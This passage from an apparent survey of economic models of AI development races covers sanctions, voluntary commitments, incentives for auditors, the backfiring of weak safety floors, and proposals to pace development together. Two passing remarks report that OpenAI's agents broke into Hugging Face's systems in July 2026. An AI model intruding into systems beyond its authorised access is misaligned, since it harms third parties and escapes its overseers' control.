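This is a weak test of shared risk because, in the formula, two unsafe developers each still keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, as if only one disaster were possible. If each unsafe developer can instead independently cause a disaster that ruins both, as in the background example, two unsafe developers keep their winnings with probability (1 − p)². With s = 1.5, safety is then better for the group when p is above 0.18, and it spreads when p is above 0.71.

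Both limits fall, but the lower one falls further, so the middle region where a standard is useful grows. Bova and colleagues also find that this region is larger when a disaster affects every firm. In that case, over-regulation is a problem only when the risk is fairly low.

If the disaster also made each developer lose as much as its share of the prize in a safe race, the limits would fall to 0.11 and 0.52. Fear of a shared disaster therefore makes developers more careful, but it also gives them a reason to want a common rule at much lower levels of risk.

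Han and colleagues find that fully shared risk removes the dilemma in a long race. This is because a disaster then ruins the conditional developer too, so that developer bears the risk that the original formula left out (the doubtful detail described above).

### Sanctions and rewards

No real ban is enforced perfectly. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies developers that enforce safety on each other. A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. It can also speed up another safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action takes effect in the next round and slows the developer that takes it.

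Suppose a sanction reduces both developers' speeds by the same amount x, up to a maximum of s. In a short race with many rounds, their condition for the sanctioning strategy to be risk-dominant over unsafe play comes very close to

p > 1 − 1/(3s − 2x).

With s = 1.5 and no sanction, the limit is 0.78, as before. If x is 1, the limit falls to 0.60, and the safe developer stops its own work to reduce its rival's speed to 0.5. If x is 1.5, neither makes any progress and the limit is 0.33, so safety can spread throughout the middle region. Sanctions therefore work here even when they hurt the sanctioning developer as much as its target. Han and colleagues note that in the usual social dilemmas, punishment promotes cooperation only if it harms the punisher much less than the target.

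When x is 1, the unsafe developer still wins but takes nearly three times as long. The sanction deters it only because time is so valuable in the model.

Sanctions that slow the sanctioning developer less can change who wins. If a safe developer gives up 0.3 of its speed to reduce its rival's by 1, it moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5. Safe development then spreads at every level of risk, even where the group would be better off taking risks, which is the same over-regulation that a ban causes.

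Rewards avoid this problem. Suppose a developer gives up an amount y of its own speed to raise a safe rival's speed by z. The rewarding strategy is risk-dominant over unsafe play when

p > 1 − (1 + z − y)/(3s),

so rewards help only if they add more speed than they cost. If the difference is 0.5, the limit falls from 0.78 to 0.67.

A safe developer that accepts rewards without giving any always does better than one that gives them. These free riders replace the rewarding developers, and unsafe developers can then replace the free riders. As a result, rewards are less effective than sanctions in most of the middle region and don't stop risk-taking when the risk is low. The exception in the middle region is a reward that slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient much more, which can reduce unsafe play by more than a sanction of the same size.

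Han and colleagues recommend rewards as the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aeroplane models and medical products. That advice assumes that discouraging useful risks is worse than allowing some dangerous ones, which people outside the race might dispute.

### Commitments that developers can refuse

Sanctions would do less harm if they applied only where safety was worth having. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose a way to do this without knowing the risk. Before a race, the two developers can agree to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and only a developer that breaks it faces a sanction, so one that openly refuses can be unsafe without penalty.

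The simulations include five strategies:

- commit and keep the promise, but never punish a rival that breaks it;
- commit, keep the promise and punish a rival that breaks it;
- commit and then be unsafe anyway;
- refuse to commit and be unsafe;
- refuse to commit but be safe.

The first two are safe only if the rival also commits. Otherwise they are unsafe, so a developer that refuses can't exploit them.

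The scheme works because it makes safety in each developer's own interest when safety benefits the group. In a short race, a developer that refuses to commit faces unsafe play and expects (1 − p)sB/(2W). Two developers that commit and keep their promise each get B/(2W), minus any cost of making the agreement. If that cost is small, committing is better when p is above 1 − 1/s, the same threshold above which safety is better for the group.

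The simulations broadly agree. Developers who openly refuse to commit dominate at low risk, and those who commit and punish broken promises dominate at intermediate risk. At high risk, most developers act safely without any agreement. The scheme still needs effective sanctions, because some developers make false promises when sanctions are weak. Han and colleagues get similar results when an outside institution, rather than the rival developer, punishes broken promises.

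This commitment device has two weaknesses compared with a minimum safety standard. Developers agree to it only for their own benefit, so they have no reason to consider harm to anyone else. Bova and colleagues say this is why voluntary agreements can't replace government targets. The simulations also cover only agreements between two developers. With many developers, a single refusal could lead all the others to develop unsafely, and Han and colleagues leave larger agreements to future research.

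### When some developers have more influence

In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to race any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put developers on a network, where they race and copy only their neighbours. Arranging developers on a grid with four or eight neighbours each makes almost no difference. But unsafe play becomes much less common in short races on a scale-free network, where a few developers, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest.

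One plausible reason is that neighbours copy a successful hub. A safe hub earns more as its neighbours become safe, while an unsafe hub does well only until its neighbours also become unsafe, which halves what it earns from each race.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then force the best-connected developers to be safe. In a short race with a disaster risk of 0.5, constraining only these developers sharply reduces unsafe play across the whole network. At a risk of 0.1, where the group would rather take risks, unsafe play falls much more gradually. A rule for a few influential developers could therefore achieve much of what a general standard would, with less over-regulation.

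In a long race, holding just the most connected developer to the safety standard is usually enough to make the whole population safe. This happens even when the developers would be better off taking risks.

In the Armstrong race and the product market of Jagadeesan and colleagues, a rule that binds only the leader can backfire. Here, by contrast, others follow the regulated hub's example. Which prediction is more relevant depends on whether rivals imitate a restrained leader or overtake it.

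The network result also depends on adding up a developer's payoffs from all its races. If Cimpeanu and colleagues divide the total by the number of neighbours, as they might if each connection had a cost, the outcome is almost the same as without a network. Being well connected then no longer makes a developer look more successful. Before relying on a few influential firms, a regulator would need evidence that other firms copy them.

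### Paying auditors to stay vigilant

All these forms of enforcement need someone to notice unsafe conduct. Bova and colleagues ask how a government should pay private auditors to do this. Their model is based on regulatory markets, a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield in which the government sets safety targets and requires each AI company to hire a licensed private regulator.

An auditor first decides whether to invest in good methods. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to be safe. In the main example, investing reduces the auditor's profit by 1, and a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a poor one never does. A company that is caught may continue, but only at half the speed of a safe developer.

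Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch does not keep companies safe, because a good auditor deters the conduct it would be paid to find. If companies are safe whenever their auditor is good, a good auditor earns no bounties and loses 1, however large the bounty is, while a poor auditor breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives". The government pays every auditor an amount g for each company, but takes the money back if the auditor misses unsafe conduct. A good auditor whose companies are safe keeps g and earns g − 1 after the cost of investing in good auditing. A poor auditor's companies are unsafe, so it loses the payment and earns nothing. Investing is worthwhile if g is greater than 1.

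In the simulations, which use g = 1.2, many auditors invest when the risk is in the middle region. But some become complacent once companies are safe, which lets unsafe conduct return for a time.

This scheme also limits over-regulation. When the risk is low, companies may stay unsafe even with a good auditor. An auditor responsible for two such companies has to catch both to keep its payment, and the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. At g = 1.2, that chance is too low to make investing worthwhile, so auditors stop investing and companies can take risks. If g were above about 2.8, auditors would keep investing and would punish companies that the model's society would prefer to leave alone.

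A higher detection rate isn't always better in this model either. With the punishment described above, Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of about 0.6 brings companies' choices closest to what is best for the group. A government regulator with the same detection rate removes unsafe conduct from the middle region more completely than private auditors, but also causes more over-regulation because it never stops enforcing.

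This advantage of private auditors matters less if disasters harm people outside the industry. Bova and colleagues find that over-regulation is no longer an important concern when the harm to outsiders is large, for example 20% of society's benefit from getting the technology as soon as possible. Larger payments and higher detection rates are then easier to justify.

The scheme's main weakness is that the government must discover the violations auditors miss. In the model, it always does. If it instead discovers a missed violation with probability v, a poor auditor keeps its payment with probability 1 − v, so investing in good methods is worthwhile only if g is above 1/v. If the government finds one missed violation in ten, it has to pay each auditor more than ten times the cost of good methods. Bova and colleagues accept that private auditors can't replace a government's own ability to monitor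 AI companies. The model also omits the time it takes to discover a violation, which can matter when systems develop quickly.

Illinois is the first US state to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement is part of the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, and starts on January 1, 2028. It covers developers of the most advanced models with annual revenues above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for a published safety framework, rather than measuring the probability of a disaster.

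The developer hires its own auditor. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to auditors they think will judge them favourably, which would weaken auditors' incentive to look for problems. The Illinois law is meant to limit this with rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. In the model, good auditing also depends on what an auditor loses when it misses something, and on whether anyone else can find out.

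## Standards for model developers and for the firms that adapt their models

The firms in the product-market models sell rival products, but many AI products pass through two firms before they reach a customer. A company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes, for example, would probably start with a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude and adapt it for clinics. Both the model's developer and the company that adapts it can make the final product safer, and a regulator has to decide which of them must meet a standard.

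Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this decision and find that a weak minimum standard for the adapting firm alone can leave the final product less safe than it would be with no standard. The firm that makes the general-purpose model responds to the standard by leaving more of the safety work to the firm that adapts it. This isn't risk compensation, because neither firm responds by building something more dangerous.

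### One product, two firms

The developer of the general-purpose model moves first and sets the technology's safety level, s₀. A specialist then adapts the technology for one industry and sets its final safety level, s₁, which can't be lower than s₀. Safety in this game has no upper limit, unlike the probabilities in the Armstrong race.

The product earns revenue of rs₁, so customers pay more if it is safer. The developer receives a share δ (delta) of the revenue and the specialist receives the rest. Each firm pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the amount:

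developer's profit = δrs₁ − c₀s₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rs₁ − c₁(s₁ − s₀)².

If either firm refuses to take part, both get nothing.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms share revenue equally. The specialist decides last, so we solve for its choice first. Each unit of safety it adds brings it 0.5 in revenue, and the cost of adding a little more is 2(s₁ − s₀) per unit. These are equal when s₁ − s₀ is 0.25, so the specialist adds 0.25 regardless of how much safety the developer has provided.

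The developer can predict this. Each unit of its own work also brings it 0.5, and the marginal cost of that work is 2s₀, so it chooses s₀ = 0.25 too. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

### How a weak floor backfires

Now suppose a regulator requires the final product to have a safety level of at least 0.49 and makes only the specialist responsible. The product already exceeds this level, but the floor still changes what happens if the developer does less.

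Without the floor, a developer that did no safety work would earn only 0.125, because the specialist would still add 0.25. With the floor, the specialist must bring the product's safety to 0.49 or withdraw. Complying costs it 0.49² = 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it complies and makes a profit of 0.0049 rather than nothing. The developer therefore cuts its safety work from 0.25 to 0 and earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875, while final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

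A lower floor can do more damage. With a floor f below 0.5, a developer that does no safety work earns f/2, which is more than 0.1875 if f is above 0.375. Every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore makes the product less safe. The loss is largest just above 0.375, where the product loses about a quarter of its safety. Floors below 0.375 change nothing.

In this model, a minimum safety standard set slightly below current practice causes backsliding, even though a cautious regulator might expect it to prevent backsliding without burdening anyone.

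A floor above 0.5 can't backfire, because the product has to meet it. With such a floor, the specialist would lose by doing all the work, so the developer does just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing. The next table uses the same formulas to compare several floors.

| Floor | Developer's work | Specialist's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
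| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict floor on the specialist alone achieves high safety, but the developer takes all the profit. The developer does best in this example with a floor of about 1.1 on the specialist and none on itself. A developer in this position would have reason to support strict rules for AI applications and oppose rules for the underlying models.

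In this example, a floor on the developer alone can't lower final safety, because the specialist still adds 0.25. But the developer pays for the extra safety and gets only half of the extra revenue, so it would leave the market if its floor were above about 0.68. This kind of rule therefore can't raise final safety above about 0.93.

### When does backfiring happen?

Laufer and colleagues prove that for any costs of this quadratic form and any revenue share strictly between 0 and 1, some floor on the specialist, set below the unregulated safety level, makes the product less safe.

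The proof compares a small loss with a larger saving. Suppose the floor is below unregulated safety by a tiny amount ε. If the developer cuts its safety work until the specialist only just complies, it loses only δrε in revenue but saves a substantial part of its safety costs. Where it can cut its work to zero without driving the specialist away, the saving exceeds the loss whenever ε is below δr/(4c₀). In the example this limit is 0.125, which gives the range from 0.375 to 0.5.

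The range of floors that backfire is narrower when the developer gets a smaller share of the revenue, because it then does less safety work to begin with and has less to save. Floors between 0.475 and 0.5 backfire if the developer gets 10% of the revenue, and floors between about 0.29 and 0.5 backfire if it gets 90%.

Laufer and colleagues find that the problem remains even if the firms renegotiate their revenue shares once they know about the floor. With a floor of 0.49, the split that maximises the firms' combined profit gives the developer about 88% of revenue. The developer then does 0.245 of safety work, almost as much as before, but final safety is still 0.49 and the specialist earns nothing. If the firms instead split revenue so that their profits are equal, the developer gets about 25% and does no safety work. Each firm then earns 0.125, a third less than with no floor.

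A standard that covers several industries can also make products less safe in some of them. Laufer and colleagues give an example with one developer and three specialists, where a common floor of 1.2 on the specialists makes two of the three final products less safe. A regulator who sets one floor for every industry will probably set it too low for the industries where products were already safest, which are the ones where it can reduce safety.

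### Floors on both firms as a commitment device

Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist raise final safety from 0.5 to 1 and each firm's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25. No other levels of safety work would give the two firms a higher combined profit. Both firms gain even though the floors only remove options, and the firms were free to do the same amount of work without them.

Each firm pays the full cost of its own work but shares the revenue from it. An extra unit of safety is worth 1 to the two firms together but only 0.5 to the firm that provides it, so each firm does half as much work as would be best for both.

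A voluntary agreement between the firms wouldn't work, because the specialist would gain by breaking it. Suppose both firms agree to do 0.5 of safety work each, and the developer does its share. The specialist, moving second, then earns 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it adds the agreed 0.5. This leaves the developer with 0.125, less than if it had never made the agreement. The developer foresees this, so it doesn't keep the agreement either. The floors remove the temptation to break it, so each firm can invest knowing that the other must do the same. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason some companies openly ask for regulation.

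Their second theorem makes the result general. With quadratic costs and any revenue share strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small ε such that both firms earn more if the developer's floor is ε above its unregulated safety level and the specialist's floor is 2ε above the unregulated final level. Each firm then has to do ε more work than before. Their gains are

δrε − c₀ε² for the developer and (1 − δ)rε − c₁ε² for the specialist.

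Both gains are positive when ε is small. A firm that has already chosen its best level of work loses almost nothing by doing slightly more, and it receives its share of the revenue from the other firm's extra work.

The theorem guarantees a gain only for small increases, but in the example the gains stay positive until ε reaches 0.5. Floors of 0.75 on the developer and 1.5 on the specialist would triple final safety and leave both firms exactly as well off as with no regulation.

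Floors on both firms can still backfire if the developer's is too low. With the developer's floor at 0.2, floors on the specialist between 0.455 and 0.5 backfire, but none do when the developer's floor is 0.25. The developer would do that much work without regulation, so the 0.25 floor would add nothing to its costs compared with having no rules. A regulator worried about backfiring could therefore start by requiring developers to keep doing what they already do, before adding requirements for the firms that use their models.

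### Adding performance

So far the firms have chosen only safety. In the full model, they also choose performance, and customers pay for both. If a firm adds p of performance and s of safety, its cost is

ap² + bs² + 2kps.

Here k is the cost interaction. If k is positive, work on either performance or safety raises the cost of the other, which is one form of the safety-performance trade-off. If k is negative, work on either lowers the cost of the other. If k is zero, the costs are independent.

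Suppose a, b and the prices customers pay for each unit of safety and performance are all 1, k is 0, and the firms again share revenue equally. Without regulation, safety and performance are both 0.5, and each firm earns 0.375. Floors on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire, as before. A floor of 0.49 raises the developer's profit to 0.43 and cuts the specialist's to 0.19. The specialist keeps more than it did in the safety-only game because it still earns money from performance.

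Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of this game numerically, combining 507 pairs of floors with 98 revenue shares. They then let the firms choose the revenue share for each pair of floors under three bargaining rules, which maximised either the sum of the two profits, their product or the smaller profit. The floors backfired under all three rules when the specialist's floor was just below 0.5 and the developer's was much lower. Both firms gained when the floors divided the work roughly equally. Combined profit was highest with floors of 0.5 and 1, as in the safety-only game.

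In a revised version from June 2025, Laufer and colleagues prove that a floor on the specialist can backfire whenever each firm's cost interaction satisfies

k < min(√(ab), arₛ/rₚ, brₚ/rₛ),

where rₛ and rₚ are the prices customers pay for a unit of safety and of performance. This condition ensures that both firms work on both attributes without regulation. With all the other numbers set to 1, it means that k must be below 1. If k is higher, each firm does better by putting all its effort into one attribute. If both choose performance, the product has no safety to lose and a floor can't backfire.

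The theorem about mutual gains has a stricter condition: the absolute value of k must be below the same limit. This excludes some cases where safety and performance strongly support each other. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the market may already encourage enough joint investment in those cases, so that floors improve safety without raising profits.

The cost interaction also determines how the floors affect performance. In the next table, the floors make each firm do 0.1 more safety work than it would without regulation. The figures come from the model's formulas, with equal revenue shares and all other numbers set to 1.

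| Cost interaction (k) | Safety | Performance | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 → 0.53 | 0.33 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 → 1.20 | 1.00 → 1.10 | 0.75 → 0.82 |

The abstract of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* mentions gains in both safety and performance. Under modest minimum standards like these, performance improves only if safety work lowers the cost of performance. When safety and performance conflict, customers get a safer but less capable product, although both firms still earn more.

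If the conflict is strong, a floor can also lead the firms to specialise. In the simulations, when only the developer had a floor, it worked on safety and the specialist worked on performance. When only the specialist had a floor, they swapped roles. Either way, neither firm paid the extra cost of working on both.

The paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Laufer's summary in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) describes the same two firms, choice of safety and performance, and two main findings.

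### What the backfiring result depends on

Both theorems assume a single developer. Competition between developers could prevent backfiring, because a specialist facing a floor of 0.49 has a strong reason to look for a safer model to build on. If a second developer offered one with a safety level of 0.25 for the same share of revenue, the specialist's profit would rise from 0.005 to 0.1875. The second developer would also earn 0.1875, so both firms would gain. Laufer and colleagues leave competition to future research. Their result is most relevant where specialists have few alternatives or switching is expensive.

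The model also leaves out everyone except the two firms. A floor that maximises their combined profit is too low if an unsafe product also harms other people. In the example, a regulator could set the floor well above that level before either firm became worse off than with no rules.

Perhaps the most restrictive assumption is that revenue rises with safety. If customers pay nothing for safety, and it doesn't make performance cheaper, unregulated safety is zero. A floor then can't backfire, but it also can't make both firms richer, because when rₛ is zero the condition for mutual gains requires the size of k to be less than zero, which is impossible. Since customers have little reason to pay to prevent a worldwide disaster, the case for standards as a commitment device between these firms applies much more to ordinary product safety than to catastrophic risk.

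In practice, a specialist may be unable to replace the developer's safety work. Laufer points out that a medical software company can't easily find vulnerabilities inherited from the underlying model. But even if safety work costs the specialist four times as much as in the example, a weak floor can still reduce safety. Safety is then 0.31 without regulation, and floors between about 0.19 and 0.31 lower it. The developer has to do a little safety work to keep the specialist in the market, but it cuts most of what it did without the floor.

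Adapting a model can also damage its existing safeguards, as Laufer and colleagues note in the revised version. Their game-theoretic model assumes that the specialist never reduces safety. If the specialist could reduce it, a high safety floor for the developer would give less protection than the game-theoretic model predicts, and the regulator would have more reason to check the final product.

### A developer with competing clients

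*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring in a model where one developer serves several competing client firms. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each client. Each client then decides how much safety training to add, and after that how much to produce.

Using the AI model lowers a client's production costs, but the client bears the cost of any resulting accidents. A travel agency's chatbot, for example, might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer benefits from safety only indirectly, because clients will pay more for access to a safer model.

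Tsoy measures safety training by the amount of data used. If the developer has used n units of data and the client adds k units, the client's total is

x = k + n^ρ,

where ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data is less useful for the client's particular task. Accidents cost the client H/x^β, where H measures how much is at stake and β (beta) how quickly extra data reduces accidents. Each unit of data costs the client λ (lambda). The client minimises its total costs by aiming for

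x = (βH/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

This target doesn't depend on what the developer has done. If β is 1 and H/λ is 100, for example, the client aims for a total of 10. It adds 6 units if the developer's work is worth 4, and 8 if that work is worth 2.

Weak floors don't backfire in Tsoy's model because clients fill the gap left by the developer even without regulation. A floor of 9 therefore has no effect. A floor of 12 makes every client reach 12, and Tsoy proves that the developer does at least as much safety work as before. In the earlier model, by contrast, an unregulated specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so a developer that does less safety work ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A floor removes that penalty by forcing the specialist to fill the gap.

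Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. The costs seem to matter most. In Tsoy's approximation, a client's choice of safety training doesn't depend on how much its rivals do. The number of rivals changes the total that a client aims for, but the client still makes up any shortfall in the developer's work. Which model is the better guide to weak floors therefore depends largely on how firms react when an underlying model becomes less safe. A weak floor on these firms is harmless if they make up the difference voluntarily, but it can backfire if they do roughly the same amount of work as before. Neither paper has data on how firms react.

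In Tsoy's model, a moderate floor on the developer's safety work leaves final safety unchanged, because clients reduce their own work by the same amount. Suppose a rule raises the value of the developer's work from 4 to 6. Each client then reduces its own work from 6 to 4, and total safety stays at 10. The rule improves final safety only if it raises the developer's work alone above the clients' target. But Tsoy finds that even a moderate floor increases the industry's total profit as long as the clients still do some safety work of their own, because the developer does the work once for all of them.

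Competition between clients pushes them to do more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. The developer may do too little safety work, because the work helps every client but bargaining gives the developer only part of the value. It does more when clients pay a fixed subscription than when they pay by usage, since usage fees make clients produce less.

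Strict floors have a drawback in this model too. They reduce profits, so clients might stop using AI or the developer might leave the market. Larger fines for accidents also raise safety and lower profits. Subsidies for safety training can raise both, but the government has to pay for them.

Tsoy's result covers smaller errors that become rarer with more training data, not catastrophic risks. The model also has almost no safety-performance trade-off, because extra data only helps a client reach the balance of safety and usefulness it already wanted. In the model, all clients are alike and there is one main developer. The formulas are approximations that hold when AI changes clients' costs only slightly, so they would not fit a technology that transformed an industry.

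### How the EU AI Act divides responsibility

The European Union's AI Act sets different safety and transparency requirements for providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and for companies that build applications such as customer service chatbots. According to Fast Company Middle East, the European Commission was preparing in 2026 to begin enforcing key provisions. Because the Act covers both kinds of company, it is closer to having a minimum standard for each than to regulating only specialists, which backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model.

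But the success of a pair of floors in the model depends on whether the developers' requirements prevent them from cutting their safety work when the firms downstream become responsible for the final product. A transparency requirement may not do this, because a developer could fully disclose a weak safety programme, and in the model that developer would have no floor.

Laufer says that the model doesn't measure any existing law. To apply it to the Act, a regulator would need to know how much safety work developers would do without the Act and how the firms that adapt their models would respond to changes in it. Laufer's and Tsoy's models differ on the second point.

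Enforcement also requires information about failures. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Act's duty on providers to report incidents has important limitations. It warns that incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act with its purpose in mind. If regulators don't learn about failures in the underlying models, they will find it easier to enforce the standard for application companies than the one for developers. In practice, only the application companies could end up bound by a minimum standard.

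## Fudenberg and Koh's race against a rising safety threshold

Most of the models so far let each developer choose its level of safety or risk once. Real AI companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other, and in 2026 several of their leaders proposed slowing down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that a more capable version of the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could cause a catastrophe.

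Pacing in Amodei's sense doesn't mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
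3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and said OpenAI would also give evaluators this access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had published an open letter on pacing that urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

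Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when firms that care only about profit would pace their AI development without intervention.

### Speeds, profits and the threshold

At every moment, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each firm's capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. A firm at the threshold can stay there by developing at speed g (pacing).

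There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the existing system stays above the threshold until the threshold rises to its level.

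If the firms' capabilities are A₁ and A₂, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂).

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development has no direct cost. Firms discount future profits at rate r, and less patient firms have a higher r.

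The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number, the effective hazard λ (lambda). This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the threshold worth the same to the firms. For two firms that start level on the threshold, the value of each strategy per unit of current profit is

pacing forever: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing forever: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

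Racing makes profits grow faster, but a disaster could end them.

### Three ranges of risk

Fudenberg and Koh first consider equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the threshold, and its strategy is a best response from any starting point. They compare a plan to always race with a plan under which firms pace when they are level on the threshold. The results depend on the effective hazard. The last column gives them for the paper's main example, where α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5.

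| Effective hazard | Equilibrium plans | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The lower limit is the point where a mutual race and pacing are worth the same to a firm. A firm that races from the threshold gets at least the value of a mutual race, whatever its rival does, so neither firm will keep pacing if a mutual race is worth more.

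The upper limit depends on whether a leading firm would slow down alone when it is on the threshold and its rival always races. If the leader paces, it avoids danger for as long as it stays ahead, but its profit grows only at the rate gα − β, which is zero in the example. Until the rival catches up, pacing is like holding an asset worth 1/3. Racing is worth more than this when the effective hazard is below 1, so the leader then prefers to race.

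In the paper's example, the effective hazard is 0.9, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.400 to each firm, and racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone if its rival is determined to race.

Racing is much more dangerous than pacing, but the two differ in value to the firms by only 14% because the firms discount the future heavily. The hazard in this example is zero at the threshold and rises steadily with distance above it. If the firms race, there is a 50% chance of disaster within 0.66 units of time and disaster is eventually certain, whereas it never happens if they pace.

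### How the threat of a race supports pacing

In the background example with a 30% risk, a lone fast developer took the whole prize. A firm that speeds up in this model gains much less. Its rival sees the change immediately and can match it, so the firm can expect a mutual race at best.

Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain pacing. Both firms pace, but if either ever stops, both race forever. The threat is credible when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because racing is then a best response to a racing rival. Under this condition, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm values it at least as much as a mutual race.

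A more forgiving strategy can also work. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up while the leader slows down, and then both pace. Suppose the leader in the example is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, which its rival can close in 0.2 units of time. The leader's choices have the following payoffs.

| What the leader does | What happens after the rival catches up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
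| Races immediately | The rival never catches up | 0.345 |
| Paces | Both race | 0.340 |
| Paces | Both pace | 0.370 |

Whether the leader should slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do later, so one company's promise to slow down may achieve little unless it changes that expectation.

Even the forgiving strategy doesn't make firms pace from every starting point. If they are too far above the threshold, they race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of danger without growth. The cutoff depends on how the hazard rises. In the paper's example, two firms level with each other would wait if they were less than about 0.65 above the threshold. If the hazard instead jumped to a constant 0.9 as soon as they crossed the threshold, they would wait only if they were less than about 0.06 above it. In that case, firms that had raced for 0.12 units of time would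 never go back to pacing.

### Faster safety progress and more patient firms

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that pace can grow almost as fast as firms that race. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, racing is the only equilibrium if g is below 0.1, both are equilibria if g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and pacing is the only equilibrium if g is above 0.55.

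The effect is weaker when the hazard rises gradually from zero, because faster safety progress also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which makes their race less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1. With the same α, β and r, this happens if each unit of distance above the threshold adds at most 4 to the hazard, whereas in their example it adds about 6.4.

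Patience helps when the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages. The next table varies only the discount rate in the paper's example.

| Discount rate (r) | Effective hazard | Equilibrium plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.26 | Pacing only |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing and pacing |
| 7 | 0.47 | Racing only |

The technology is the same in all three rows, and so is the danger at every distance from the threshold. The effective hazard therefore can't be measured by studying AI systems alone, because it also depends on how much developers care about the future.

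### Why hidden models make pacing harder

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability at every moment. But AI companies usually have internal models more advanced than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between developing a model and deploying it. Until the model is deployed, the rival cannot see it, and it produces no profit or danger.

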